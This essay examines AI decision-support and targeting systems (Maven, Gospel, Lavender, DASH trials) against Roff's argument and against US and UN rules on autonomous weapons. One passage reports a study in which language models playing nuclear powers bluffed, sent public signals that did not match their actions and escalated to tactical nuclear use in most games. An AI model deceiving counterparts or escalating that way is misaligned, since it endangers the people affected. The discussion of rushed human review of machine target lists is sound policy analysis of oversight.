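A government could instead set the trade-off as a number and let the machine do the arithmetic. In the earlier numerical example, the power station was the first target for a government willing to give up 0.05 days of delay to avoid one death. Suppose the allied reinforcements will now arrive in seven days instead of ten. Delay after the seventh day is useless, so the station's score falls to 7 − 40 × 0.05 = 5, while the bridge still scores 6 − 4 × 0.05 = 5.8 and should come first. If nobody entered the new arrival date, the machine would still attack the station, killing 36 more people than an attack on the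 bridge would, for one more useful day of delay.

So this arrangement can work, but only if somebody keeps noticing which developments matter and changing the instructions, including the number set on the first day. Roff and Moyes ask for something similar when they say that a system must follow a change in its user's goal and give assurance that it has done so. Noticing such developments is much of what commanders and governments do in a war, which counts against Roff's claim that handing target lists to a machine makes them redundant.

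Matching objects to a description is different from judging what is worth attacking, but the same drone can do either, depending on its orders. An order to destroy "important" trucks leaves the drone to judge which trucks matter, while an order to destroy the nearest truck does not, and a commander short of time has good reason to give the vaguer order. Sari expects the division of labour to shift as the technology improves, and writes that the present line "is not fixed". People can keep the strategy if they go on writing precise orders and revising them as the war changes. That takes time and staff, and armed forces want the machines largely because they are short of both.

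## Do today's AI targeting systems bear Roff out, and do the rules cover them?

Two years after the strategic robot article, Roff surveyed the weapons that armed forces already had. The Red Cross had asked for data because diplomats discussing autonomous weapons kept citing the same two or three examples, such as the Harpy. Roff searched public sources for deployed systems from the main manufacturers in five of the largest arms-exporting countries (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany) and built a database of 284 weapons. She recorded which of about 20 capabilities each one had, including navigation, homing and target identification.

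The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, describes three indices that she built from these answers. Self-mobility is the ability to move without help, self-direction relates to identifying targets, and self-determination covers setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had the abilities covered by the third.

Roff's 2014 argument depends on weapons that can work out what is worth attacking. In 2016, armed forces had almost none of these, though they had plenty that could find a target. She expected newer weapons to need more self-determination. *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, a Popular Science article about the survey, asked what would happen if machines replaced human decisions instead of informing them.

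The most important development since the survey is that planning has mostly gone into decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or plans to people who formally make the decision. This fits Sari's point that a weapon can't carry a headquarters' computing power. The survey could not have picked up this development because it counted only weapons.

### Maven

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. It now puts satellite images, video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff match them with units that could attack.

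Official figures on Maven mostly describe how widely the armed forces use it. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel do (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). But many of these people presumably never handle a target, since the system also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

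The best figures on approval speed come from the press. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described an American targeting officer who could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Even two minutes is short, but both figures cover only the sign-off, and other people may have studied the target beforehand.

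Maven also seems to have become more like Roff's list-making machine. In early 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for a wave of more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The command had also tried software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon, but the software often did worse than people. Two years later, the Washington Post reported that Maven, now running with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign against Iran and ranked them by importance.

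Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot and when, and that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. This is compatible with the Post's account, because an officer can make the final decision about every target on a list that software has ranked. The officer will probably start at the top, though. Neither account explains what "importance" meant or who defined it, which is the important question for Roff's argument. Planners kept much of the strategy if they gave the system a goal and a set of weights, but if they only asked a language model for the most important targets, the model supplied the weights.

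Faster targeting isn't necessarily more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology arrived. This is evidence against assuming that better detection will protect civilians by itself. It doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, since a military may adopt new tools at the same time as it fights more intensely.

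### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used AI to generate more targets than its staff could produce by hand. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 new targets a day, and the army attacked half of them.

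Most of what outsiders know about the second system, Lavender, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. Officers approved each target after about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

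The Israeli military disputes this. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that no AI system decides who is a militant, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides disagree most about how much checking happened, and only records of individual approvals could settle that.

If the officers are right, Lavender is a poor example of a machine taking over strategy, because people still made some of the biggest choices. They decided how high a score made a person a target, which affected the number of targets, and how many civilians an attack was allowed to kill. In the railway example, this is like a government choosing *w*, the number that sets how delay is weighed against deaths, and leaving the arithmetic to the machine.

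It is a better example of what can go wrong when people keep the strategy only in that form. A limit of 15 or 20 deaths stays the same whether killing the militant achieves a lot or almost nothing, so it isn't even a trade-off. The score also doesn't measure whether killing thousands of junior militants would help Israel achieve its aims. The US Air Force's warning about "blind target servicing" seems to apply, and the software let the army do it much faster.

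### Who has become redundant?

Roff's prediction about redundancy has partly come true for analysts. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how an American army corps used Maven in exercises. She reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the efficiency of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than an invasion, so the hundredfold reduction in staff is probably overstated, but even a tenfold reduction would remove most of the people whose arguments used to shape a target list.

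People can also keep their jobs but lose their influence over targeting. If one officer spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names, the review would take about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour per name, it would take more than 18 years. An army that wants to use such a long list quickly has to hire many reviewers, shorten the list, or accept reviews that can't catch much. The officers in Abraham's report describe reviews of this last kind, and one could fairly call their approval redundant.

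Roff's prediction does badly at higher levels of decision-making. American and Israeli political leaders decided to fight these wars and chose their aims, and commanders set the limits on civilian deaths. These accounts also don't describe any machine that rewrites its own mission, as the robots do in Roff's story about 2034. Her claim that command would suffer has more support, because officers have approved machine-generated targets too quickly to be able to explain them, although nobody lost control of a weapon.

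### Can the machines plan?

The US Air Force has tested software on work closer to a commander's in DASH, a series of trials near Las Vegas. Military battle managers and software from several companies proposed courses of action for the same kind of problem, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a new threat. In one 2025 trial, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said afterwards that not all of the software's plans were workable. A plan might, for example, rely on a sensor that was no use in the weather.

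The results soon improved. The Air Force reported that in a later trial, 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best software against people in general. Battle managers might also do better with more time, though they may not have it in a real battle. Still, the result counts against Roff's 2015 view that there were no grounds for expecting machines to surpass people at battlefield decisions.

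However, the organisers had already decided what the plans were for. A judge can call a plan viable if the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapon suits the target. That takes skill, but the judge doesn't have to ask whether destroying the target is worth forty lives or might drive away an ally. The trials therefore tested the planning questions that can be answered with data. We can infer little from them about whether software would choose a sensible *w* or notice that the war's aims had changed.

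Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, gave language models more of the strategic problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, sent a public signal and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

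The models bluffed, tracked whether their opponents kept their word, and planned accordingly. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. OpenAI's model was mostly restrained and lost when a game had no fixed end, but it became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

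This is strategic reasoning by any ordinary standard, so it is hard to maintain that a machine couldn't do strategy at all. It is less clear whether the models had good strategic judgment. Nobody would die in the game, so a model may have treated it as a contest to win. Payne did not run the same crises with human leaders, who also escalate in war games, and companies have since replaced all three models. The effect of the deadline seems more likely to carry over to real planning. If a detail of the set-up can change how much destruction a model will accept, officers who ask it to rank targets may unknowingly choose the trade-off by how they describe the situation.

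### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which defines them and is due for another update. The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

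A semi-autonomous weapon normally avoids that review. The directive, as quoted by Sari, defines it as a weapon meant to engage only targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator". The definition allows the machine to find targets, alert the operator to them and even prioritise them, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. On Roff's argument, prioritising can be the strategic part, but the directive treats it as a supporting function. It also doesn't say how long an operator must look at a target to have selected it.

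Maven is arguably even further from the directive's main concern, because it is not a weapon. Sari makes the same distinction in international law, arguing that the rules on weapons cover an autonomous weapon, which applies force, but not a decision-support system, which informs a decision to use it. Horowitz separated planning systems from weapons because he found planning systems more worrying, but the legal distinction results in less scrutiny of them.

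### What the UN talks agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group spent three years writing elements for a possible agreement and adopted its report in September 2026.

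Some of its work answers Roff's original worry quite directly. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time, and to limit its target types, duration, area and the number of attacks it could make by itself. Under these rules, a weapon could not have moved from the bridge to the power station on its own.

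The draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Maven and Lavender identify targets and may help select them, but they don't engage them, and a person intervenes before an attack. So software that produces a target list falls outside the definition if somebody approves the list.

A weapon that then attacks the targets on that list raises the question of what it means to "select" a target. In 2016 Roff complained about the American definition that "we don't really know what 'select' means here", and delegates were still arguing about it ten years later. The final draft excluded weapons sent against a specific target or "specific group of targets" that people had chosen. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, Ireland called this a loophole,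 because an operator's assessment goes out of date as a weapon travels further and searches for longer. Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead, to make clear that a human must have picked each one.

The chair kept the original wording but, according to the United Nations transcript, stated for the record that the phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. The definition covers a weapon that chooses among the members of a broad class, as the Harpy does.

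This distinction makes sense for a Harpy, but it works less well for a list from Lavender. An officer who approves a hundred names at 20 seconds each has formally determined a group of targets. If that is enough, the software falls outside the definition because it doesn't attack, and the weapon does too because a human chose its targets. One could reply that the officer hasn't really determined anything. Bangladesh's wording wouldn't settle this either, since it requires a human to pick each target but doesn't say how much thought that takes.

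The final report also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, safeguards close to what Roff and Moyes thought meaningful human control required of the technology. Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Turkey put on record that this should not mean constant direct control.

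In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The final decision reflected little of that support, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and at about half past three on Saturday morning it became "elaborate". The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

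Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants would mostly not cover target lists. Its August working paper, ICRC (2026), proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the railway bridge or the power station, which are military objectives only because of how the enemy uses them. But software could still put the station first on a list of targets for a pilot to bomb.

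The ordinary law of war does apply to the people who approve such a list, and twenty seconds will often be too little time for the verification it requires. But the law doesn't specify who should choose the settings that produced the list. NATO's governments would still approve the target sets. But if software assigns people to the set "enemy fighters" by scoring them, lowering the cut-off could add thousands of people to the target list without changing the set's name, and the governments might never hear about it.
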